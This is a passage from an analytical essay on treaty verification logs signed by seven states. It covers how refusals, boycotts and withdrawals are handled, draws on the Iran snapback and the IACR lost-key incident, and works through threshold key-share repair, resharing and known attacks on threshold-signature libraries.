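A treaty could require any party that refuses to sign to send a written objection within a day, naming the checkpoint and the problem. Some problems, such as a failed consistency proof, are easy to check, but the others need inspectors to check B's claim that an entry is false. If B says it will sign after the others lift a tariff, they know it is extorting them.

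A state can still give a false reason for refusing, but others can test a specific reason. If a government reports a broken device, for example, they can offer it a replacement. The duty to object also makes silence itself a breach of the treaty, so nobody has to prove why the state was silent.

Publishing objections immediately may make disputes worse. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, examine the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating. They found that public disputes can harden into fixed positions, and recommend raising concerns early and confidentially in a joint commission. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study of Cold War nuclear diplomacy, adds that the chance to blame an opponent in public has often derailed cooperation.

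The parties could therefore keep each objection private for, say, two weeks and publish only its hash, which would prevent the objector from rewriting it later. If an objection is based on conflicting checkpoints, however, the parties should publish the checkpoints immediately, because readers may be relying on a false history.

### Boycotts and rules that work by default

A boycott of the key ceremony takes longer to cause harm, because operating keys that are already certified keep working. If each ceremony certifies keys for two quarters, as suggested earlier, the boycott has to last through two ceremonies in a row. Three parties would have to stay away to block a 5-of-7 ceremony, but one is enough if the ceremony key needs all seven.

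A deadline for attending may not help. New START's joint commission had to reschedule a cancelled meeting within 45 days, and the United States accused Russia of failing to do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

The treaty could instead let certificates renew automatically unless five parties vote to end them, so a boycott would have no effect. But a stolen operating key could then stay valid for years if the parties were too divided to revoke it.

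The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a default in a similar way. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto sanctions. Under the deal's "snapback" rule, if one participant complained of serious non-performance, the Council had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically, so a permanent member could use its veto to end the relief but not to preserve it.

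France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the rule in August 2025. On September 19 the resolution to continue sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). A week later China and Russia proposed a six-month extension, which also got only four votes (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes snapback as a mechanism that "cannot be blocked". Iran's response, as that title indicates, was to suspend an arrangement with the UN's nuclear inspectors.

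The default had formally restored the sanctions, but appointing monitors and extending their mandate still required consent. The Council could not agree on members for the panel of experts that was supposed to monitor the sanctions. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which 11 of the 15 members supported (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

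A treaty log would have the same limitation. A default can protect a certificate from a boycott because the certificate can stay valid without anyone acting. But a treaty clause can't produce a checkpoint, which needs five devices to perform a calculation.

Snapback also left the two sides disagreeing about whether it had happened. Britain argued that the rule required only a notification, while Russia saw "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to invoke it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Diplomats can work around two readings of a rule for a year, but log software can't, because readers in A's territory might accept a certificate that readers in B's reject, and the two groups would trust different checkpoints. Any automatic rule should therefore depend on a date or a count of valid signatures,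 not on whether a party has behaved badly.

Withdrawal is easier to plan for because its date is known in advance. If A leaves, the other six parties can keep the threshold at five, which lets them tolerate one refuser and three double signers. If they lower it to four, they can tolerate two refusers but only one double signer. They should certify the new rule before A's last day, while a full quorum is still available. If they use a joint key, they also need to deal with the key share that A may keep.

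### Ransom or consent

Critics of vetoes see them as a way for a state to obstruct an agreement until it wins concessions. A US ambassador accused Russia and China of trying to "neutralize" the committee that oversees the Iran sanctions, VOA reported. Lawfare interprets the New START suspension as an attempt to gain leverage over American policy on Ukraine. A state with a veto over hourly checkpoints would have 24 chances a day to demand concessions.

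Russia's ambassador saw the committee dispute very differently, accusing other members of misusing the Council's authority to "settle political scores" with Iran, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On this view, a veto stops a majority from speaking for a state that disagrees. Whatever its merits in the Iranian case, the principle is serious, because a government hasn't really consented if it couldn't refuse.

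The form of signature affects how much this matters. A joint signature appears to represent all the parties, so A has good reason to object if five others can make one without it. If C to G sign separately, their signatures identify those five and attribute nothing to A. Separate signatures therefore give A much of what it would want from a veto, while letting the others continue. A could still fear penalties based on checkpoints it rejected, which is a reason to require a separate decision, with its own voting rule, before anyone imposes a penalty.

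The sanctions dispute is an example of such a division. The committee decides by consensus, but the Council sets its own agenda by a vote that permanent members cannot veto. In March 2026, Russia and China opposed a briefing on the committee's work. The Council put it on the agenda by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The two states had also objected to the committee's draft report, which a majority could not issue in the committee's name because it needed consensus.

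A treaty could treat an hourly checkpoint like the meeting, and a change of members or quorum like the report. The comparison is limited because delegates vote in one room, where everybody can see who is present, so the Council's rules were never designed for a member that somebody has cut off. The dispute also spread to other business, with Russia and China blocking the Council's work programme for March and members unable to agree on who should chair other committees. Treaty parties should keep hourly signing separate from budgets, appointments and inspections, because a quarrel over any of these could otherwise stop the log.

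### When the dissenter is right

Without a veto, a majority can also abuse its power. Suppose the operator changes an old entry and B's device refuses to sign. Five other parties sign anyway, and their governments publicly accuse B of obstruction. To a reader who counts signatures, the checkpoint looks valid and B looks uncooperative.

B can still expose the change with an earlier checkpoint that it saved. The treaty could build on that proof by having readers' software stop accepting new checkpoints as soon as any party presents two valid ones that conflict, until the parties resolve the matter. Every party would then have a veto, but it couldn't use it for extortion because the veto requires evidence that no party can manufacture alone. Three dishonest parties could create a conflict to halt the log, but three parties can halt it anyway by refusing to sign.

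B is in a weaker position if the missing entry never appeared in a signed checkpoint. Suppose Laboratory P reports a run at 2:10 p.m. and the operator deletes the report before the 3:00 checkpoint. No earlier signature covers the entry, so the new checkpoint is consistent with the previous ones. Laboratories should therefore sign their entries and send them to all seven parties as well as the operator. B could then show the signed report and ask why the log doesn't contain it. The other parties would have received the same report, and each would have to explain why it signed a checkpoint that omitted the entry.

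## When key shares are lost or their holders leave

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to annul an election because one of the election's three trustees, Moti Yung, had lost his part of the decryption key. Members had voted online for a month using Helios, a system that encrypts every vote. All three trustees had to take part in the count, so that no two could collude to read votes or fix the result. In its announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), the association blamed "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said the result was technically impossible to recover.

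The association reran the election with a 2-of-3 threshold, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). It also introduced a set procedure for handling keys, and Yung resigned as a trustee, as heise online's *WTF* reports.

If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key during an election, a 3-of-3 rule fails 5.9% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule only 0.12%. But a 2-of-3 rule lets two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. Adding a fourth trustee and using a 3-of-4 rule would have kept that protection, with a failure rate of 0.23%.

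*REACTIVE*, a study of election trustees by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes the Helios arrangement as even more fragile than a single key, because losing any one of several keys stops the count. The arrangement is attractive because it is simple. Its key-generation code fits in about a dozen lines, while a threshold version takes several rounds of secret messages and is much harder to review.

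### Lost votes and lost signatures

If the treaty parties lose their joint signing key, they can't sign new checkpoints, but they can still verify every old one, because verification needs only the public key. Losing a decryption key, by contrast, makes the data it protected unreadable. The only decryption key suggested for the treaty so far would protect the spare certificate for a second quarter, and the parties could replace that certificate at another ceremony.

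In March 2026, three days before a national vote, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt warned the federal government that it might not be able to decrypt the votes cast online. Officials tried three USB sticks, all with the correct code, and none worked, a government spokesperson told Swissinfo. The canton never counted the 2,048 votes, and its online voting trials were still suspended on November 30, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026).

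Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), by a researcher who has spent years looking for flaws in the voting system, infers that the sticks held passwords from which the system derives the election board's secret key. The software wipes these passwords from the set-up computer after use, which is a sensible precaution but meant that only the sticks still held them.

Nobody has publicly established why the sticks failed. Swissinfo reported that prosecutors found indications that raised an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. Reversemode suspects that somebody entered wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves, but offers no direct evidence. When several cantons published their review in September, as Canton de Neuchâtel's *Incident de Bâle-Ville* (2026), the results of an outside investigation were still pending. If each stick independently had a 1% chance of failing, all three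 would fail one time in a million, so a single cause is much more likely than three separate faults.

### How long seven shares last

Suppose each treaty party has a 2% chance per year of losing its key share, independently of the others. There are no public figures on how often governments lose such things, so 2% is only an illustration. The chance that a given share survives ten years is p = 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, and the chance that its holder loses it is q = 18.3%. A 5-of-7 key survives if at most two shares disappear:

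p⁷ + 7p⁶q + 21p⁵q² = 24.3% + 38.1% + 25.6% = 88.0%

The key therefore has a 12% chance of becoming unusable within ten years. If the parties check all seven shares once a year and rebuild any that are missing, the key becomes unusable only if at least three are lost in the same year. The chance of that is 0.026% each year, or about 0.3% over ten years.

| Rule | Key dies within ten years, no repair | With yearly checks and repair |
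|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 2.4% | 0.005% |
| 5-of-7 | 12% | 0.3% |
| 6-of-7 | 38% | 8% |
| 7-of-7 | 76% | 76% |
| A, B and any three others | 36% | 33% |

Repair can't help a 7-of-7 key, because losing even one share makes the key unusable. A joint key that signs the list of members and requires all seven parties to do so would therefore probably not last a decade without backups.

These figures leave out faults that destroy several shares at once, as a flaw in a popular HSM might. If there were also a 1% chance each year of a fault destroying three shares together, the 5-of-7 key would have about a 10% chance of being lost within ten years, even with yearly repair. Buying different devices would then reduce the risk more than checking them more often.

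The parties can check their shares every year without revealing them. Each party's device contributes to a signature on a test message, and the other parties verify that contribution against the party's public value. Seeing that the device switches on isn't enough, since the share inside may be damaged.

The problems above apply to joint keys. If each party signs with its own key, a party that loses its key makes a new one, and the others certify it with the ceremony key. The main danger is losing the ceremony key or any joint key installed in monitoring devices at the factory.

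### Rebuilding one share

Suppose G's device burns in a fire. Any five of the other parties can rebuild its share without revealing their own shares or the private key. The shares are points on a polynomial f, and party G is at position 7, so its share is f(7). Shamir's method normally combines shares to find f(0), but the same arithmetic gives the value at any position r:

f(r) = sum of μᵢ · f(i)

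μᵢ = product of (r − j) / (i − j) over the other helpers j

If each helper sent G its term μᵢ · f(i), G could divide by μᵢ, which is public, and learn that helper's share. The helpers therefore mix their terms first:

1. Each helper splits its term at random into five numbers that add up to it. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other four helpers.
2. Each helper adds up the five numbers it now has and sends the total to G.
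3. G adds the five totals, which gives f(7).
4. G raises g to this power and compares the result with its public value from key generation.

The 2-of-3 key in the earlier examples had the shares 1, 4 and 7. If party 3 loses its share, the 7, parties 1 and 2 can help it rebuild the share using arithmetic modulo 11. Their factors are −1 and 2, so their terms are −1 · 1 = 10 and 2 · 4 = 8. Party 1 splits its 10 into 4 and 6 and sends the 6 to party 2. Party 2 splits its 8 into 9 and 10 and sends the 9 to party 1. Party 1 then computes 4 + 9 = 2, and party 2 computes 6 + 10 = 5. Party 3 receives the 2 and the 5 and adds them to get 7. This matches party 3's public value, because 6 · 8³ and 2⁷ both equal 13 modulo 23.

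Repairing a lost share always takes as many working shares as signing does. If four parties could rebuild a fifth share of a 5-of-7 key, they could then sign, so the threshold would really be four. The parties can therefore restore a lost share only while at least five of the seven still work.

This limit is stricter under the both-rivals rule. If the others could rebuild A's piece of the key, A would have no veto, so nobody else can restore the piece if A loses it. A and B must each keep their own backups, and the 33% in the table is almost entirely the chance that one of them needs a backup and has none.

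With the threshold ML-DSA scheme by Celi and colleagues, repair is simple copying, because two other parties already hold each of the lost pieces.

Before helping, the parties must be sure they are dealing with G. Otherwise, an impostor who claimed to have lost the share would be given a working one. G should therefore sign its request with its identity key and confirm it through its embassies. The parties also need to know what happened to the old device, because repair gives G the same share as before, and if a thief has the device, the copy on it still works.

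### Backups inside a government

A party that keeps its own backup doesn't have to ask for help, but each copy is another target for thieves. *Enabling Threshold Custody for the Lightning Network with Nested Threshold Multi-Signatures* (Gerhart, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives Bitcoin examples of both theft and loss. In 2019, attackers stole 7,000 bitcoins from an exchange in a single transaction. One owner forgot the password to an encrypted drive holding hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of bitcoin.

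Splitting the share again can reduce both dangers. A's government could divide its share 2-of-3 among its foreign ministry, its defence ministry and an embassy. The table covers ten years in which nobody checks or replaces anything, assuming each storage place has a 2% chance per year of losing what it holds and a 1% chance per year of having it stolen.

| How A stores its share | A loses it | A thief gets it |
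|---|---|---|
| One device | 18% | 10% |
| Two full copies | 3% | 18% |
| Split 2-of-3 | 9% | 3% |
| Split 3-of-5 | 5% | 1% |

If all seven parties kept two full copies of their shares, the chance of the joint key becoming unusable would fall from 12% to about 0.1%, while the chance of thieves collecting five shares would rise from about 0.01% to 0.3%. With these numbers the copies are worth having, but a party more worried about theft than accidental loss would do better to split its share instead.

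If a party gives another party a backup of its share, fewer parties are needed to use the key. Benaloh and colleagues describe three trustees around a table who each give a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each then holds two of the three keys, so any two trustees can decrypt. If seven treaty parties did the same with the shares of a 5-of-7 key, three parties, no two of them neighbours, would hold six shares, and three conspirators rather than five could forge a checkpoint. States should therefore keep their backups at home or in their own embassies.

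A still needs a way to sign with its divided share. It could combine two pieces in one HSM for each ceremony, which is reasonable a few times a year but leaves the whole share in one place during signing. For hourly signing, A could keep the pieces apart. Gerhart and colleagues built a system for two-party joint signatures in which one party is itself a group of devices, and the other party can't tell. In their test, a group of four devices, any three of which could sign, added 3.8 milliseconds to each payment. Nesting a group inside a FROST signer would need its own design and security proof.

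The group must also agree on what it has already signed. Gerhart and colleagues require three of four devices, more than are needed to stop a thief, partly because with a lower threshold one dishonest device might get an honest one to sign an outdated balance. A's devices would face the same problem with checkpoints. In a 2-of-3 split, two different pairs can share just one device, so if that device is hacked, it could make A sign two conflicting versions of a checkpoint.

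The ban on backing up nonces applies to these copies too. Operators of one signing system must delete all prepared signing data before making a backup or when restoring one, according to mpcsec, a website about the security of such software.

### Issuing new shares

Repair is the wrong remedy when somebody may have copied a share, or when the membership changes. The parties then need resharing, which gives everyone new shares of the same private key. Aumasson and Shlomovits (2020), in *Attacks to deployed threshold signatures*, and again in *Attacking Threshold Wallets* a year later, studied how real software does this. For a key with threshold t, it works as follows:

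1. Any t current holders act as dealers. Dealer i multiplies its share sᵢ by the usual factor λᵢ, so that the dealers' results add up to the private key s.
2. Each dealer picks a new random polynomial hᵢ with hᵢ(0) = λᵢ · sᵢ and publishes commitments to it.
3. It sends hᵢ(j) to each new holder j, who checks the value against the commitments.
4. Each new holder adds up the values it has received. The sum is its new share.

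The new shares lie on the polynomial h₁ + h₂ + …, whose value at zero is still s. Everyone can confirm that a dealer used its real share by checking that the dealer's first commitment equals its old public value raised to the power λᵢ.

In the small example, party 3 leaves and a newcomer joins at position 4. Parties 1 and 2 hold the shares 1 and 4, and their factors are 2 and −1. Each party multiplies its share by its factor and deals out the result, so party 1 deals out 2 and party 2 deals out −4, which becomes 7 after adding 11.

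| Dealer | Polynomial | For party 1 | For party 2 | For party 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 2 + 6x | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Party 2 | 7 + 9x | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Combined | 9 + 4x | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The private key is still 9, but it now lies on a different line. Party 3's old share, 7, isn't on this line, so combining it with a new share gives the wrong key.

Resharing, like repair, needs t working shares, because fewer than t shares contain no information about the private key and so can't be used to create new shares of it. The new threshold can differ from the old one, and a party can receive a share without being a dealer.

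Regular resharing also protects against a thief who collects shares over time. Someone who steals two shares of a 5-of-7 key in 2027 and three more in 2028 can use the key if the shares stayed the same, but not if the parties replaced them in between and deleted the old ones. Threshold ML-DSA can't use this method directly, because the pieces of its key must be small numbers and randomly resharing them would make them large.

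A newcomer's position also needs checking, because the share at position 0 would be the private key itself. *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021), by the security company Trail of Bits, reported that six software libraries let an attacker steal other users' keys, or crash their computers, by choosing a malicious position before key generation or resharing. Signers' devices should reject a position that, after taking remainders, is zero or matches another signer's.

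### When some parties delete and others don't

In the library that Aumasson and Shlomovits examined, a party overwrote its old share if it received valid new values, but stopped and kept the old share if it received an invalid one. In the attack they called "forget and forgive", a dishonest dealer sends valid values to some parties and invalid values to others, which leaves the group with a mixture of old and new shares that don't work together. A single dishonest member can carry out the attack, and in some cases so can an outsider who can corrupt selected messages.

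Suppose G does this while the seven parties reshare a 5-of-7 key. If G sends valid values only to A, B, C and D, those four have new shares while E and F keep old ones. Neither group can sign alone, but G can supply the fifth new share, so nobody can use the key without G's consent. If G instead splits the other six evenly, each side has three shares, or four with G's help, which is still too few to sign. Once the parties have deleted their working data, the key is permanently lost.

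The library's developers added a final round in which every new member sends an acknowledgement, and nobody saves their new share until all the acknowledgements have arrived. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING’s Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) found that this can make the problem worse. In its example, four members with a threshold of three admit a fifth, who sends an acknowledgement to two members and a failure notice to the other two. The first two switch to their new shares while the others keep their old ones. Neither pair has enough matching shares to sign, so the newcomer can demand a ransom. Acknowledgements help only if everyone is certain to receive the same message, a broadcast problem that also arises in key generation.

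The parties must also count each dealer's commitments, as in key generation. Trail of Bits warned in *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) that a dealer who publishes too many could raise the threshold above the number of parties, making an existing key unusable and unrecoverable.

All these attacks need somebody to delete an old share too early. Kondi, Magri and colleagues, in *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, use the term "unanimous erasure" for the property that prevents them, which roughly means that honest parties all delete or none do. They study the harder case in which some devices are offline during the change and catch up later. Seven governments at a ceremony can do it more simply:

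1. Each device saves its new share next to the old one.
2. Two different quorums, covering all seven parties, sign a test text with the new shares.
3. Delegates in one room read out the results and sign a statement that every new share works.
4. Each party checks the signed statement and only then deletes its old share.

If a delegate refuses to sign, everyone keeps both their old and new shares. The old shares still work, so five parties can try again without that delegate as a dealer. This leaves the old shares open to theft for a little longer, but a thief would need five of them within that time.

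### Old shares in a departed state's safe

Suppose A withdraws from the treaty and the other six reshare the key among themselves. A's old share doesn't work with the new shares, but it still works with other old ones, and resharing hasn't changed the public key. In the small example, party 3 left with the share 7. If party 1 secretly kept its old share, 1, the two can combine their shares using the factors for their positions, 7 and 5. They get 7 × 1 + 5 × 7 = 42, which is 9 modulo 11, the private key.

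Any five old shares of a 5-of-7 key can therefore sign for as long as readers accept the public key. Readers can't distinguish the signature from one made with new shares. Even if the parties raise the threshold to 6-of-7 when they reshare, five old shares are still enough to sign.

Resharing protects the key only if at least three of the seven original holders delete their shares. Holders can't prove that they have deleted ordinary shares. *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* (2024) uses quantum states, which can't be copied, to build shares that holders can prove they have deleted. To use this scheme, treaty parties would need to store the shares in quantum hardware for years between ceremonies.

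Each withdrawal increases the remaining risk. While all seven states are members, a forgery requires five members who are willing to break the treaty. If three states have left with their old shares, they need only two current members who also kept theirs. After five such departures, the former members could sign without any current member. If the key is a ceremony key, they could also appoint new signers.

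Resharing is thus enough when a member leaves on good terms, or when a thief may have one or two shares. The parties need a new key, with a new public key, in three situations:

- Former members and thieves might together hold five shares from the same set, counting any current member that the others don't trust to delete.
- The parties have raised the threshold and want the higher number to be binding.
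- Fewer than five shares still work.

After a hostile withdrawal, it seems wise to change the key immediately, even though one old share is harmless. This is because the six remaining parties can still sign with the old key, but may not be able to after another dispute.

### When the old key can't introduce its successor

As long as at least five shares work, the parties can replace the key by using the old one to sign a certificate for the new one and giving readers time to accept it, as with the DNS root. If only four shares survive, the old key can't sign anything. A monitoring device that trusts only that key then can't distinguish a genuine successor from an impostor's key, so the parties have to prepare for this in advance.

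One way to prepare is to also store the parties' seven public identity keys in each device, which then accepts a new joint key if five of the parties have signed it. Five is the right number when the joint key is 5-of-7, because any five parties could already use the old key to certify a successor, so the rule gives no group new power. Requiring all seven would repeat the IACR's mistake. The private identity keys should be kept in different buildings from the key shares, or one fire could destroy both.

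A device with little memory can store a 32-byte hash of a successor key's public key. The parties generate the successor at the first ceremony and keep its public key secret. If they lose the main key, they publish the successor's public key and use the successor to sign a message telling devices to switch. The device checks that the public key matches the stored hash and that the signature is valid. The hash also hides the successor's public key from anyone who could compute the private key from it. If nobody repaired either key for ten years and their losses were independent, the chance of losing both would be about 1.4%, compared with 12% for one. Independence requires each party to keep its two shares on different types of device in different places.

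Without either preparation, inspectors have to install the new key by hand on every device, with several parties watching. People with updatable software are easier to reach. They can get the new key from several governments that distrust one another and compare the copies, just as a state that was absent from the first ceremony would check its result.

The log also has to continue from where it stopped. The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but nobody can ask laboratories to repeat a year of research. The parties could restart it as follows:

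1. They compare their saved copies of the last checkpoint that the old key signed.
2. They generate a new key and sign a notice with their identity keys. The notice gives the old key, the size and root hash of its last checkpoint, and the new key.
3. The new key signs a checkpoint of the current log, and the operator supplies a consistency proof from the last old checkpoint.
4. Readers reject any checkpoint signed with the old key that is larger than the size in the notice or inconsistent with its root.

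The fourth step matters because nobody can prove that a share is lost. Three parties could claim to have lost their shares while keeping them, and two more might join them later, so readers should treat a lost key as they would a stolen one.

As after any stall, the parties can check the entries that arrived during it only against provisional checkpoints and the signed entries that laboratories sent them directly.
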